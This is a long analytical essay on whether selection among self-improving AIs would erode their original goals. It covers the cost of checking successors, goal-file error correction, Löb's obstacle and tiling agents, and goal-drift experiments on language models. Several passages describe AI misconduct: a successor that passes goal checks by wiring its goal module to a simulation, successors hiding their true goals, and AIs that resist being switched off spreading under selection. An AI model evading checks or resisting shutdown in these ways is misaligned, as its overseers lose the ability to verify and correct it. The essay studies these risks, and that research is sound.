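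In their exchange, Christiano accepted that an actor who cares less than average about the long term will end up with less influence over it, but he regarded this as a one-time loss. In the model, if P wastes half its machines on early paperclips and then becomes patient, S goes from one per million to two per million and stays there. A loss of 10% in every round is far more serious because it compounds. Wei Dai thought that even a one-time loss could forfeit much of the potential value of the universe. That is a fair worry for people, but it gives little reason to think S would displace P.

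The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, looked for rivals whose strategy nobody else would want to copy. His main example is a more extreme kind of locust, which burns resources as fast as possible for the sake of growth. It might burn most of a new galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maker would hesitate to do this because it wants to turn galaxies into paperclips. Two paperclip makers with different goals could agree not to race so wastefully, but locusts have no reason to join such an agreement because they like the race.

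Shulman had considered this kind of burning. His Eudaimonians would also do it at first, as long as they gained more from burning each system than they lost. But as the universe fills up, fewer unclaimed places remain and extra speed gains them less, so they would stop well before the end, while the locusts would keep going. How much a paperclip maker would lose this way depends on how much extra speed burning a galaxy gives, which is unknown.

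The answer also depends on whether the locusts can take places that someone else already holds. One commenter on the talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80%, because distances are large and an early arrival can protect its holdings with a small part of its resources. On this view, letting locusts spread unchecked loses about 20% of the future's value in expectation. The commenter considered it a serious complication that the most efficient large structures in space might be easy targets. Carlsmith said people often tell him they are confident about defence in space, but he did not share their confidence.

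He also admitted that his argument was a little unfair, since he could pick the rival from all possible value systems. It would be very surprising if none of them had an advantage. To displace the others, such a rival would also have to arise in practice and become numerous before they settle everywhere.

Even then, S might not take over completely. In the model, S has the same advantage whether it is rare or common, but in nature a species' advantage often shrinks as it spreads, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025) gives the example of plankton, which compete fiercely in an ocean with few obvious niches, yet no single species has displaced the rest. As one species spreads, the others do better by specialising against it.

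Paperclip makers could benefit from something similar. Two P machines have no conflict over who makes the paperclips, because each values the other's as much as its own, whereas two S machines that each favour their own successors are rivals. If S machines became common, they might waste so much on fighting one another that a small, united group of paperclip makers would do better. The paperclip makers would have to recognise one another, which could be easier for machines that can read each other's code.

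### The cost of checking a successor

Delaying paperclip production works only if the machine that eventually makes them still has that goal. Storing the goal may take almost no resources, but checking that each new, more capable design will pursue it takes time and resources. A rival that accepts any powerful successor can skip the check and start building.

This is the best counter-reply to Shulman and Christiano, because it explains how the goal again puts P at a disadvantage even if P is patient. If the check takes 10% of every round, a perfectly patient P still leaves only 1.8 successors to S's 2.0, and the wait is 131 rounds, as before. A machine might also hold back by refusing a promising new design because nobody can verify it, or by making fewer copies of itself because it can't be sure that they will all stay loyal.

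The essay that sets out this argument at length calls the machines that prosper *autopoietic agents*. An agent is autopoietic if its actions can be expected to increase the number and influence of agents similar to itself. This defines the agent by its behaviour and leaves open what it wants. A competent paperclip maker could qualify, as could an agent that follows strict moral rules which happen to help it spread. It is close to true by definition that autopoietic agents come to control the future. The more interesting question is how similar a successor has to be, which the definition doesn't specify.

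Selection favours that similarity, or fidelity, because an agent that makes sure its successors resemble it will have more successors like itself. But ensuring a close resemblance takes effort, and an agent that puts less into it can build more successors. The essay concludes that selection favours an intermediate level of fidelity, which depends on the circumstances.

A second invented example shows how this could happen. Each P machine is now perfectly patient and can check its successors lightly, thoroughly or not at all. A disloyal successor and all its descendants behave like S, so they never check anything and each leaves 2.0 machines a round. The line starts from one loyal machine.

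| Check | Share of each round it takes | Successors that stay loyal | Loyal successors per loyal machine | Round in which disloyal machines become the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90% | 1.80 | 7th |
| Light | 2% | 99% | 1.94 | 47th |
| Thorough | 10% | 99.99% | 1.80 | 67th |

The thorough check keeps the line loyal for longest, but it leaves very slightly fewer loyal successors per machine than no check at all. The light check leaves the most. By the 47th round, a line that checks lightly has about 34 times as many loyal machines as one that checks thoroughly, even though slightly more than half of its machines have lost the paperclip goal. If several such lines competed, the ones that checked lightly would become the most common, and a shrinking share of their machines would keep the goal.

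This result depends on the share of a round that each check takes in the table. If the thorough check took only 1% of a round, it would leave 1.98 loyal successors and beat the light one. The example shows that selection can favour imperfect fidelity, but it doesn't show that checks in real machines would take similar shares of a round.

The same reasoning limits how careless S can be. A machine that accepted any powerful successor would sometimes build one that wanted paperclips, or one that had no interest in building anything. Those successors wouldn't inherit its carelessness, so selection couldn't favour it. The most successful machines would probably care that their successors also put successors first, and care little about their other traits. That might still be easier to check than a lasting devotion to paperclips, because successor-building can be observed in every round, while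 a patient paperclip maker may go a long time without making a paperclip.

The argument that selection would continue also draws on human parallels. Some countries founded colonies that broke away and became so influential that their reckless founders ended up shaping the world more than cautious countries did. Deeply religious people sometimes avoid learning things that might disturb their faith, which can make it harder to gain knowledge and power. And the most powerful societies today are not those that police their members' beliefs most strictly. A critic called the last comparison contrived, since human values are partly innate and authoritarian societies do worse in many other respects. People flee them for reasons that have little to do with how stable their values are. The parallels illustrate how guarding a fixed goal could hold software back, but not by how much.

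The essay suggests, as open speculation, that the best level of fidelity is lowest near a new frontier, such as an unclaimed region of space or an unexplored family of computer designs. Whoever arrives first gets the most from fresh resources, and an unfamiliar design is harder to verify. If this is right, the pressure against checking would be strongest during rapid improvement, when the paperclip maker has been through the fewest rounds. Once resources ran short and designs became familiar, checking would put careful machines at less of a disadvantage.

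### How many rounds would there be?

Critics of the counter-reply think that selection will rarely get the rounds it needs. One of them argued in the comments that an AI that can design a successor is already at least as good at AI design as the best humans, and that each successor will be considerably more intelligent. The AI probably builds one successor at a time. After a handful of rounds, the latest machine will know how to pass on its goal reliably, and selection will have had almost no time to work.

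On this view, most of the work of checking successors is done once. The first machine may have to work out most of the theory for itself, but it then has its goal written down in a clean form and a method for passing it on, so later upgrades are almost trivial. A civilisation that is taking stars apart easily has the resources to do ten times as much checking as it needs, and a successor that turned against it would destroy far more than the extra checking uses. The critic accepted that fierce competition might push an AI to build a successor too quickly and lose part of its goal, but expected this to happen rarely and only in the early stages.

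The defender replied that the problem gets harder as the machines become more capable. A superintelligence could almost certainly work out in five minutes how to give a human-level mind the right goal, but it might not be able to do the same for another superintelligence. Each new kind of design could need new ideas, so no easy method would ever cover them all. The defender gave the example of a neural network that has come to want paperclips and now wants a better version of itself on specialised hardware, but may understand its own weights too poorly to reproduce the goal.

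The two sides disagree about whether the share of a round that a reliable check uses falls towards zero as machines improve. If it falls to a trillionth, P again has to wait 14 trillion rounds. If it stays at 1%, the wait is about 1,375 rounds, and a long competition could easily last that long. The defender didn't claim to have settled this, and put the chance that competition goes on shaping values indefinitely at more than 30%. That seems reasonable given how little evidence there is, though it leaves the displacement claim well short of a prediction.

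The one gap in the critic's argument is that reliable checking doesn't undo earlier mistakes. With the light check in the table, about 5% of the line is disloyal after five rounds. If checking then became perfect and used no resources, selection would stop and the disloyal share would stay at about 5%. The disloyal machines wouldn't displace the paperclip makers, but the paperclip makers would still have to live with these rivals or get rid of them.

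Neither a paperclip maker nor an AI that cares about people would choose to build a pure replicator, so one could only come from a mistake or from human designers. The critic conceded that if people built several AIs at about the same time and one already cared only about replicating, it might win. S would then not need drift to arise, and a starting share of one per million would be far too low.

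### Why care for successors, and not just copy?

So far S has only had to build more machines. According to the original objection, machines would also come to care for their successors. Selection can seem to work against such care if we confuse two meanings of "selfish", since people often say that selection favours selfishness. Behaviour is selfish in the evolutionary sense if it helps the agent's own line at the expense of others. It is selfish in the motivational sense if the agent acts only for its own benefit.

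A parent's care for a child is usually altruistic in motive, because the parent wants the child to do well for the child's own sake, but selfish in the evolutionary sense, because it spreads the parent's genes. A babysitter who works long hours purely for money has a selfish motive, but the work is altruistic in the evolutionary sense if it helps a stranger's child grow up and leaves the sitter with fewer children.

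A machine that gave up its resources, or even its existence, for a better successor would therefore count as selfish in the evolutionary sense. A machine that was selfish in the motivational sense might refuse because it wanted to keep running. If better designs kept appearing, the first machine's line would be more successful, and selection would remove machines that looked after only themselves.

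Selection can favour either caring for successors or making as many as possible, depending on the surroundings. Suppose one machine builds 2.4 successors a round and gives them no further help, while another builds 2.0 and uses the rest of its effort to equip and guard them. In a dangerous, crowded world, perhaps 70% of the first machine's successors and 95% of the second's survive to build their own. The first machine then leaves 1.68 surviving successors and the second 1.90, so selection favours care. In an empty, safe world, where 95% survive either way, the first leaves 2.28 and the second still leaves 1.90, so selection favours making more copies. Care is therefore more likely to spread during the long competition over fixed resources than during the initial burst of growth.

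However, a machine can protect its successors without valuing them for their own sake. Hanson (2021) argued in *On Evolved Values* that selection would eventually turn the behaviour into a goal. Instead of valuing descendants in the abstract, humans have what he called a big mess of habits and desires, which produced descendants well enough in the surroundings where they evolved. Bostrom had made the same point by remarking that few men try to donate as much sperm as they can, although it would be an excellent way to have more children. Hanson expected that, with enough further selection, descendants would know that they simply value having more descendants, because an abstract goal is a better guide than a set of habits when circumstances keep changing. He applied this prediction to both biological and artificial descendants, and repeated it for artificial creatures in *Coming Commitment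 Conflicts*.

He thought it didn't matter much who set the rules. If a world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour whoever was best at winning its approval. The only alternative he saw was for a strong government over the entire civilisation to stop evolution or slow it drastically. He thought this would risk a slow decay and wasn't worth it. Bostrom had also concluded that avoiding a bad outcome might require a singleton, and was more willing to consider one.

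A paperclip maker might not need the new goal, because if it calculates well, it will protect its successors whenever a devoted parent would. *When does competition lead to recognisable values* makes this argument in reply to Millidge, who had argued that friendship, play and curiosity could evolve among competing AIs because they help animals cooperate and explore. A sufficiently capable AI can work out when it would benefit from behaving like a friend, so it doesn't have to be one. Millidge had already accepted part of this. He described human values as rough rules that save people from calculating when to cooperate, and he thought that machines with enough computing power might do the calculation every time.

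Selection can favour real care only if caring machines behave differently from calculating ones. They might do so when calculation is slow or uses a lot of resources, and they certainly would when a successor had stopped wanting paperclips. A paperclip maker would then have a reason to withdraw its help and perhaps take the successor apart, while a machine that cares about its successors for their own sake would go on supporting it. If the changed successor is good at building further machines, the caring machine's line grows faster. This kind of care has the same effect as skipping the check on a successor's goals, because the machine has less need to find out what its successor wants before helping it.

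None of this would make the machine care about anyone outside its own line. Millidge listed several further conditions for cooperation with others to evolve, including roughly equal power, repeated dealings and a memory of who has cheated. Humans facing a much more powerful population of machines would not meet the first condition.

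## Can a self-improving AI pass its goal on intact?

A line of machines can drift away from paperclips only if some successors have a different goal from the machine that built them. In the two-type model, even one such error per million successors was eventually enough to convert half the line. If the goal is stored in a file, a machine could make these errors almost arbitrarily rare. If the goal is spread through a system that has to change in order to improve, it is much less clear how rare they could be.

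### Copying a goal file

Stored data can become corrupted, so engineers use error-correcting codes. These add extra bits that let a computer find the bits that have changed and restore them. The simplest code writes every bit three times and takes the majority value. Hard drives and DVDs use far more efficient codes.

A cryptographic hash can show whether a copy of the goal has changed. It turns a file of any length into a short string, and changing even one bit of the file changes the string unpredictably. A machine that has stored the hash of its goal can compute the hash of a successor's copy and reject the copy if the two differ. With a 256-bit hash, a common length, a randomly damaged copy has about one chance in 10^77 of passing. A machine that checked a trillion damaged copies every second for a trillion years would have less than one chance in 10^45 of accepting any of them.

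The hash reveals damage but can't repair it, so the machine also needs spare copies. Suppose it keeps ten, each with a 1% chance of going bad in any year, and once a year it replaces any bad ones with copies of a good one. It loses the goal only if all ten go bad in the same year, which has a probability of 10^-20. Over a trillion years, the risk is about one in a hundred million. Ten more copies would reduce it to about one in 10^28.

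This matters for the debate over lock-in, the possibility that whoever controls advanced AI could fix its values for an extremely long time. With any given amount of redundancy, errors will corrupt the goal over a long enough period. But each extra copy in this example divides the yearly risk by a hundred, so a modest number of copies is enough for any period a paperclip maker is likely to care about. The copies also need maintenance, because a magnetic drive left untouched for a billion years may fade entirely, leaving no data for error correction to use.

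The calculation also assumes that the copies fail independently. A bug in the checking program, or an enemy who reached every copy, could damage all ten at once. Hashes help against enemies because a different file with the same hash is extremely hard to construct.

In an online exchange about paperclip makers, one participant concluded that the analogy with biological mutation doesn't hold for a machine with hashes and backups, so it could lose its goal only through bad decisions. Another replied that the machine might never have studied cryptography, because it judged making paperclips a better use of its time. A third pointed out that nobody can build very advanced computers without error correction, so a machine that builds them will have the technique. The defenders of goal preservation seem to have won the argument about accidental damage to files.

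### The same bits with a different effect

An improved successor must differ from its maker. Even if the maker copies its goal file exactly, the file's effect depends on how the rest of the successor reads it and acts on it.

Suppose the file defines a paperclip as a bent piece of wire that can hold sheets of paper together. The first machine recognises paperclips much as people do. A later successor thinks in terms of atoms, and has to decide whether a bent wire a thousandth of a millimetre long counts if it can hold two equally tiny sheets. If it decides yes, it will fill the world with things its maker would have rejected, even though the file is unchanged and its hash still matches.

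The system could also bypass the file. A forum essay that compares self-improving AI to a perpetual motion machine describes a successor that leaves the original goal module untouched, so that it passes every check, but connects it to a simulation while a new module makes the real decisions.

The argument that error correction would lock in an AI's goals works best if the AI keeps those goals cleanly separate from the rest of its thinking, so that it can learn and improve without changing them. Otherwise, the AI has to work out what the whole successor will do, and the successor may be more intelligent than it is.

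### Why a proof is hard to get

The strictest check would be a mathematical proof that the successor will serve the goal. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes research on when an agent's properties "tile", meaning that the agent has no motive to change them over time, so they repeat like tiles on a floor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff began this work in a 2013 draft, *Tiling agents for self-modifying AI, and the Löbian obstacle*, which considers agents that act only when they can prove that an action meets some criterion.

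The difficulty arises as follows.

1. The first machine takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is good for paperclips.
2. Its successor follows the same rule and uses the same system T.
3. The first machine can't list everything the successor will do and check each action, because a more intelligent successor will think of things its maker can't predict.
4. So it has to argue in general terms that the successor will act only on proofs in T, and that its actions will therefore be good.
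5. For that, T must be able to prove, about any action, "if T proves that this action is good, then it is good".

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out step five, even though anyone who uses T presumably trusts it. If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T also proves P. So T can prove that its own proof of a statement would be reliable only when it can already prove the statement. If T proved this for its proofs about every action, it would also prove that every action is good for paperclips, including melting down the factories. The first machine could therefore approve its successor only by using a standard of proof that would also let it approve any other action.

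To prove the theorem, suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P". Let L be a sentence equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". Any system that can do enough arithmetic contains self-referential sentences like this. If T proved L, it would also prove "T proves L", and P would follow. This reasoning can be carried out within T, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves P". Combined with the assumption, this gives "if T proves L, then P". That is equivalent to L, so T proves L. T therefore also proves "T proves L", and from these it proves P.

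An AI can avoid this problem by giving its successor a weaker proof system, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. Each successor must then do the same for the next. If the first AI's system is a hundred levels above the weakest, the line ends after a hundred successors. Each successor can also prove less than its maker could, which is at odds with self-improvement.

Other solutions work under special conditions. Soares (2014) reported in *Tiling agents in causal graphs* that certain proof-based agents can approve successors similar to themselves if they can prove that their environment has some convenient basic properties. He showed that causal graphs (diagrams of what influences what) with a particular structure provide one such environment.

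Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they contain sentences that refer to themselves. Models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on these logics, so the problem isn't limited to self-improving AI. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid it. But any such logic must give up something that Löb's proof uses, and a machine using it might not be able to do all the reasoning it needs.

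Some critics think the Löbian obstacle is a distraction. Programmers routinely prove facts about what particular programs will do, although no method can settle such questions for every program. These critics want evidence that the obstacle would affect a real AI. This is a fair demand, and no current AI acts only on proofs. But routine proofs usually concern limited properties of programs whose workings people understand. A paperclip maker would need to know that a mind more capable than its own will keep the goal of making paperclips, and even if the obstacle were solved, it would still need a way to state this as a theorem.

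### Trusting a successor without proof

In 2013, Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. A machine that requires only 99.9% confidence in a successor's reasoning doesn't run into the same contradiction. Demski and colleagues built on this to prove some tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, which they presented as preliminary sketches.

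In their simplest theorem, the agent chooses its responses to every situation it might face all at once. They assume that the world rewards or punishes only outward behaviour. The agent then never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could have chosen the behaviour that the modification would produce. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying, since an agent that decides everything in advance has no later self to trust. The assumption about outward behaviour also failed when other agents could inspect a paperclip maker's goal and reward it for changing that goal.

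In a more realistic theorem, the agent chooses one action at a time, without knowing what it will do later. But the theorem assumes that the agent either estimates the value of its later choices as accurately as if it knew them, or overestimates it. Estimating it that accurately is like knowing how good your next move in chess will be before you know what the move is. The theorem also assumes that each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one situation, whereas retraining a neural network would change its response to a great many at once.

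Even under these assumptions, the theorem shows only that the agent never *strictly* prefers a modification. It does not rule out changes that the agent considers exactly as good as staying the same. Such changes do no harm if the agent's judgement is right. If its judgement is slightly wrong, though, they can introduce errors into the line of successors even if no machine aims to.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives the best-developed theory of reasoning under this kind of uncertainty. It covers uncertainty about facts that a reasoner could deduce from what it already knows if it had more time, such as the output of a long computation. The reasoner's probabilities behave like prices in a market where traders buy and sell shares that each pay one dollar if a particular statement is true. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy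 can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

For example, suppose a program can output only 0, 1 or 2, and a share in the correct outcome pays $1. If the three prices add up to 90 cents, a trader can buy one share of each and make a sure ten-cent profit. A logical inductor can't leave such opportunities open forever, so its prices end up totaling $1 long before it has worked out the right answer.

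Logical inductors also trust their own future reasoning. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that this creates no paradox, although an inductor can access its later beliefs only with limited precision. Roughly, if it supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, then under that supposition it already gives the statement at least about 90%. This is close to what the paperclip maker wanted from T and couldn't get.

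But the guarantee applies only in the long run. *Logical Induction* proves that a logical inductor remains one even if you ruin all its beliefs on the 23rd day, so a machine that builds its most important successor on that day can't rely on the guarantee. The theorem also concerns beliefs, not goals. A machine could use it to trust its later self's beliefs about the world and still have no reason to think that its later self will want paperclips. Demski and colleagues added that logical induction doesn't yet support a suitable version of the decision theory they study, partly because the reasoner's early beliefs can be almost anything.

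Research on tiling has been more successful at ruling designs out. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for researchers to join the project, treats an agent design as faulty if an agent built that way would choose to turn itself into something of a different kind. That standard rules out most existing decision theories. The call also acknowledges that the work is a long way from giving non-obvious advice.

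### Do the errors add up?

A machine that accepts a successor without proof that it shares the machine's goal takes a small risk of losing that goal. Whether it would take the risk is a separate question. Over many rounds, how the risk changes matters more than its initial size. The figures below assume a single line of successors, no competition, and no way to regain a lost goal.

| Risk of losing the goal | Goal intact after 10 rounds | Goal intact after 1,000 rounds |
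|---|---|---|
| 1% in every round | 90% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% in every round | 99% | 37% |
| 1% in the first round, then half the previous risk each time | 98% | 98% |

In the last row, the line has about a 98% chance of keeping its goal forever, because the risks add up to only about 2%. If the risk falls more slowly, from 1% in the first round to 0.5% in the second, 0.33% in the third and so on, the line will eventually lose its goal, but its chance of still having the goal stays above 50% for roughly 10^30 rounds. So the dispute is largely about whether machines become better at passing on their goals as they become more capable.

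One optimistic argument is that a self-improving machine's goals could form a sequence that approaches a limit. The machine starts with a goal that has three parts: to achieve some aim, to replace the goal with a better version that keeps its spirit, and to fulfil the new version. Each new version contains the same instruction, so it leads to another. The limit would be an infinite goal that contains itself, and improving it would leave it unchanged, just as an endless row of ones stays the same if you put another one at the front. Ordinary set theory doesn't allow a set to contain itself, but a consistent variant does. With a suitable measure of the distance between goals, it seems plausible that later goals in the sequence would differ less and less.

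Nobody has proved that a self-improving AI's successors would keep to the spirit of its original goal. The AI judges each new version by its current idea of that spirit, which may already have shifted.

Even if the series does converge, the goal it settles on may be far from the first one. The argument's example is the Koch snowflake, which starts as a triangle and gains a smaller triangle on the middle of every side at each step. After a hundred steps, the changes are far too small to see, but the finished snowflake has 60% more area than the original triangle, and more than half of that gain comes in the first step. This conclusion is part of the argument, which predicts that a line of machines would become stable late in the process but gives no reason to think that goals close to human ones would survive the early rounds. If a paperclip maker's line followed the same path, its goal would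 eventually stop drifting, but perhaps at something other than paperclips.

The perpetual-motion essay takes the opposite view, that every method of preserving goals will eventually fail. It argues that no system can reliably put a goal into a system more intelligent than itself, because the successor could hide its true goal. Reading the successor's code wouldn't be enough to rule this out, since programmers learn more about a program by running it than by reading it. Small changes might also go unnoticed and build up like mutations.

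The worry about small changes is stronger than the worry about deception. A successor has a motive to hide its goal only if that goal already differs from its maker's, so deception explains how an error survives a check but not how it arises. The maker can also test the successor while it is unfinished and still less capable than its maker. And the fact that every method could fail doesn't mean that every method will, as the last row of the table illustrates.

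The essay's historical evidence doesn't help much either. Mammals don't share the values of fish, and modern people don't share those of Stone Age people. But fish never tried to control their descendants' values, and a self-improving AI might.

### When the goal has no file

Today's AI systems don't store their goals in a separate file. A language model is a neural network made up of billions of numbers, and what it tends to pursue depends on all of them together. A hash of those numbers would show that a copy is exact, but further training changes the numbers, so every improved version would fail the check.

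The system prompt is the nearest thing to a goal file. It contains the standing instructions that a developer gives the model before it starts work, and it usually stays in the model's context, unchanged, throughout a task. Experiments on goal drift test whether the model continues to act on it.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The goal given in the prompt was to maximise profits in some runs and to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies the model invested in in others. The researchers divided the stocks into two groups so that no purchase could serve both goals. In each simulated quarter, the model received new prices and messages that pushed it towards the other goal, such as emails from unhappy stakeholders or news of a competitor's success. None of these messages included an instruction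 to change its goal.

The drift score compares each run with a baseline run without pressure. If the model spends 80% of its budget on the right stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, it scores 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, average scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for maximising profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for minimising emissions. So the models drifted from both goals, but much further from profit. Adding a passage that told the model this was its one and only goal reduced the drift significantly in every case. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest setting.

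The method slightly exaggerates small amounts of drift. If a model does better under pressure than in the baseline, the score for that pair of runs is zero rather than negative. A model that didn't drift but whose purchases varied at random would therefore have an average score above zero. This effect can't explain scores of 0.5 or more.

Another experiment by Arike and colleagues, closer to the original objection, looked for early signs of what they call intrinsification, in which an AI starts to treat an instrumental goal as a permanent one. The prompt told the model to pursue one goal for a while as a step towards a second, and then to switch to the second. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the models drifted from the second goal afterwards. Some of this drift was inaction, such as failing to sell the stocks bought for the first goal.

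A paperclip maker that spends a thousand rounds building successors before it makes a paperclip is in a similar position. If it works like these models, it might never switch to making paperclips. Its line would then put successors first, so something like displacement could happen without selection between variants. The likely cause is a growing tendency to continue whatever pattern the earlier text contained, which Arike and colleagues found alongside the drift. A machine that planned ahead and understood its own goal might not have this weakness. The longest of these tests also covered only a few dozen simulated quarters.

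### Drift that one agent inherits from another

If drift comes from copying a pattern, a new agent might pick it up by reading an old agent's work. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with newer models in the same stock-trading simulation. It used a simpler drift score, which for a fully invested fund is the share of its money in the wrong stocks. A model can bring the score back to zero by selling those stocks.

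Over 30 steps of pressure to abandon the profit goal, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at zero drift, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then took a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had each of the other models continue it for ten steps, with access to the full record. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which hadn't drifted on their own, now drifted too, generally further than GPT-4o-mini had. Versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the profit goal.

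A harder version combined the handover with a change of goal. GPT-4o-mini spent 32 steps on the temporary goal of reducing emissions and continued for ten more steps after it should have switched to profits. A newer model then took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others correctly identified profit as the current goal and invested new money accordingly, but they kept the old environmental stocks. They may have misunderstood the task, but Menon and colleagues counted this as drift because the prompt told the models to use the entire budget and the same models had recovered perfectly in other settings.

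A model can also inherit a goal from its own earlier actions. In another test, the researchers changed the system prompt after 15 steps to give the opposite goal, but kept the record of the model pursuing the first one. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently continued with the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. A strong tendency to put the system prompt above a user's instructions didn't reliably prevent drift. Qwen3-235B did better than most models on a direct test of that tendency, but was among those that drifted most readily.

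The researchers also tried a simulated emergency room, where the prompt told the model to put insured patients first and the pressure was to treat the sickest first. Many people would prefer the model that drifts here. A high score shows that a model has departed from its instructions, which may be because it learned other values in training. The effect of a handover depended heavily on the setting.

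Drift can be heritable, which is the important result for the displacement claim. A successor can resemble its predecessor in a way that neither its instructions nor its usual behaviour would predict, and the third step of the objection requires this kind of resemblance. But the successors inherited the drift through a written record, and none of these models built or trained its successor. Each test had a single handover, from a run the researchers chose because it showed drift. The drifting agents also did not leave more successors than the others, so there was no selection pressure towards drift.

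The intact prompt also limits drift over many handovers, because a successor can go back to it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of agents that take over from a loyal predecessor begin to drift, and that 90% of those that take over from a drifting one keep drifting while the rest recover. The share of drifting agents then rises to about 9% and stays there, since as many recover as begin to drift. If 99% keep drifting, the share settles at 50%. But once a machine can also rewrite the instructions, a drifting agent can leave its successors a changed goal, with no original to go back to.

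## Is there natural selection among AI systems?

In the handover experiments, agents inherited drift from one another, but the drifting agents left no more successors than the others. Outside the laboratory, AI systems differ a good deal in how often people copy, build on and imitate them. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that these differences will subject AI to natural selection, and that selection will favour selfish machines. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can meet the conditions for natural selection but doubt that selfishness follows, and much of the disagreement is about who does the selecting.

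### Do AI systems meet the three conditions?

Lewontin's conditions for natural selection are variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success. Hendrycks expected variation because companies, armies and private users will adapt AI to their different purposes. He thought a variety of AIs more likely than a single AI that escapes from a laboratory and takes control of the world almost overnight, which would leave very little variation for selection to act on.

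An AI system can inherit traits from an older one when developers modify the old system, reuse its design and training methods, or train a new system on data that the old one produced. AIs may also inherit traits by imitating one another.

Hendrycks used web browsers to illustrate reproductive success. Internet Explorer lost its users as the web changed, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Chrome has no desires, but its design spread even to a rival's product because people copied it.

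The conditions are therefore easy to meet, but they don't determine which traits will spread. The Price equation, a general formula for evolution that Hendrycks cited in support of his argument, shows why:

change in the average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w* × Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* measures a trait in each system, *w* is the number of copies the system leaves, *w̄* is the average of *w*, and Δ*z* is how much the copies differ from the original. The covariance term measures selection, because it is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more copies. The other term measures changes made in copying, including deliberate corrections.

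Suppose that half of all AI agents resist being switched off and leave 1.2 copies each, while the obedient half leave 1.0. Selection alone would raise the resisters' share from 50% to 54.5%. But if developers retrain one in ten of the resisters' copies to be obedient, the share falls to 49.1%. If they keep retraining at that rate, it settles at 40%, and if they retrain more than one in six, resistance dies out. This invented example shows that people can reverse the effect of selection without removing any of Lewontin's conditions.

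### Why Hendrycks expected selfish AIs

Hendrycks called an AI selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whatever its motives. In his example, some companies tell their AIs "don't break the law" and less responsible companies tell theirs "don't get caught breaking the law". An AI with the weaker rule can do everything the other AIs can and has a few extra options. Even if it rarely uses them, its owner may gain an advantage, and competitors may copy the system.

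Selection could also favour AIs that are hard to switch off. If a company can remove one AI in a minute but has built another into its daily operations, the second will probably last longer, even if neither wants to survive.

In Hendrycks's scenario, people check their AIs' work carefully at first, then stop after months without a serious mistake. They hand over vaguer tasks, along with bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Eventually AIs design other AIs, and the systems with the fewest constraints improve fastest and drift furthest from their designers' intentions.

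He doubted that cooperation would protect people. Animals often help relatives, or partners who can return the favour. Humans aren't related to AIs and would have little to offer AIs much more capable than us. AIs could still help one another, so the mechanisms that produce cooperation in nature might unite them against us.

Hendrycks came closest to the displacement claim with an idea he called fitness convergence. If AIs can edit their own values, some may come to value their own propagation directly. Valuing anything else would then put an AI at a disadvantage, so the values of competitive AIs would converge on propagation, eliminating the paperclip goal along with everything humans care about.

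This prediction seems too strong. A patient paperclip maker can expand almost as fast as a pure replicator. If it judges changes by its present goal, it has no reason to change that goal unless other agents reward it. Fitness convergence would need a steady supply of AIs whose values changed by mistake, or AIs that never had a stable goal to protect.

Hendrycks proposed several countermeasures. Developers could train an AI to follow a simulated "moral parliament", in which delegates for different moral theories bargain and vote. They could add an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks unacceptable actions even when nobody is watching. They could also use other neural networks to inspect the AI's inner workings. Governments could regulate AI as they regulate aviation, and sign treaties to limit military uses.

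Hendrycks also suggested helping AIs with different goals to band together against any AI that tried to seize power. This would work only if no single AI were stronger than the rest combined, and it would be disastrous if the group turned on people. He acknowledged that every measure had flaws and hoped that using several together would make up for them. Most of his proposals would give people more say over which AIs spread, much as breeders control which animals have offspring.

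### Selection by breeders

Dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions, as Boudry and Friederich point out. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. But breeders have mostly favoured meek and friendly animals, and people often put down dogs that attack humans, so the result is roughly the opposite of selfishness.

Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether evolution occurs, but argue that it matters enormously for what evolves. Hendrycks's examples of selfishness include lions that kill their rivals' cubs and cuckoos that trick other birds into raising their young, which are behaviors that nobody bred into these animals.

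Boudry and Friederich compare kinds of evolution using Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space. Its dimensions include how faithfully parents pass on their traits, how consistently small changes in traits lead to small changes in success, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Typical Darwinian populations score highly on all of these. Computer viruses that spread without mutating and empires that grow without reproducing are marginal cases.

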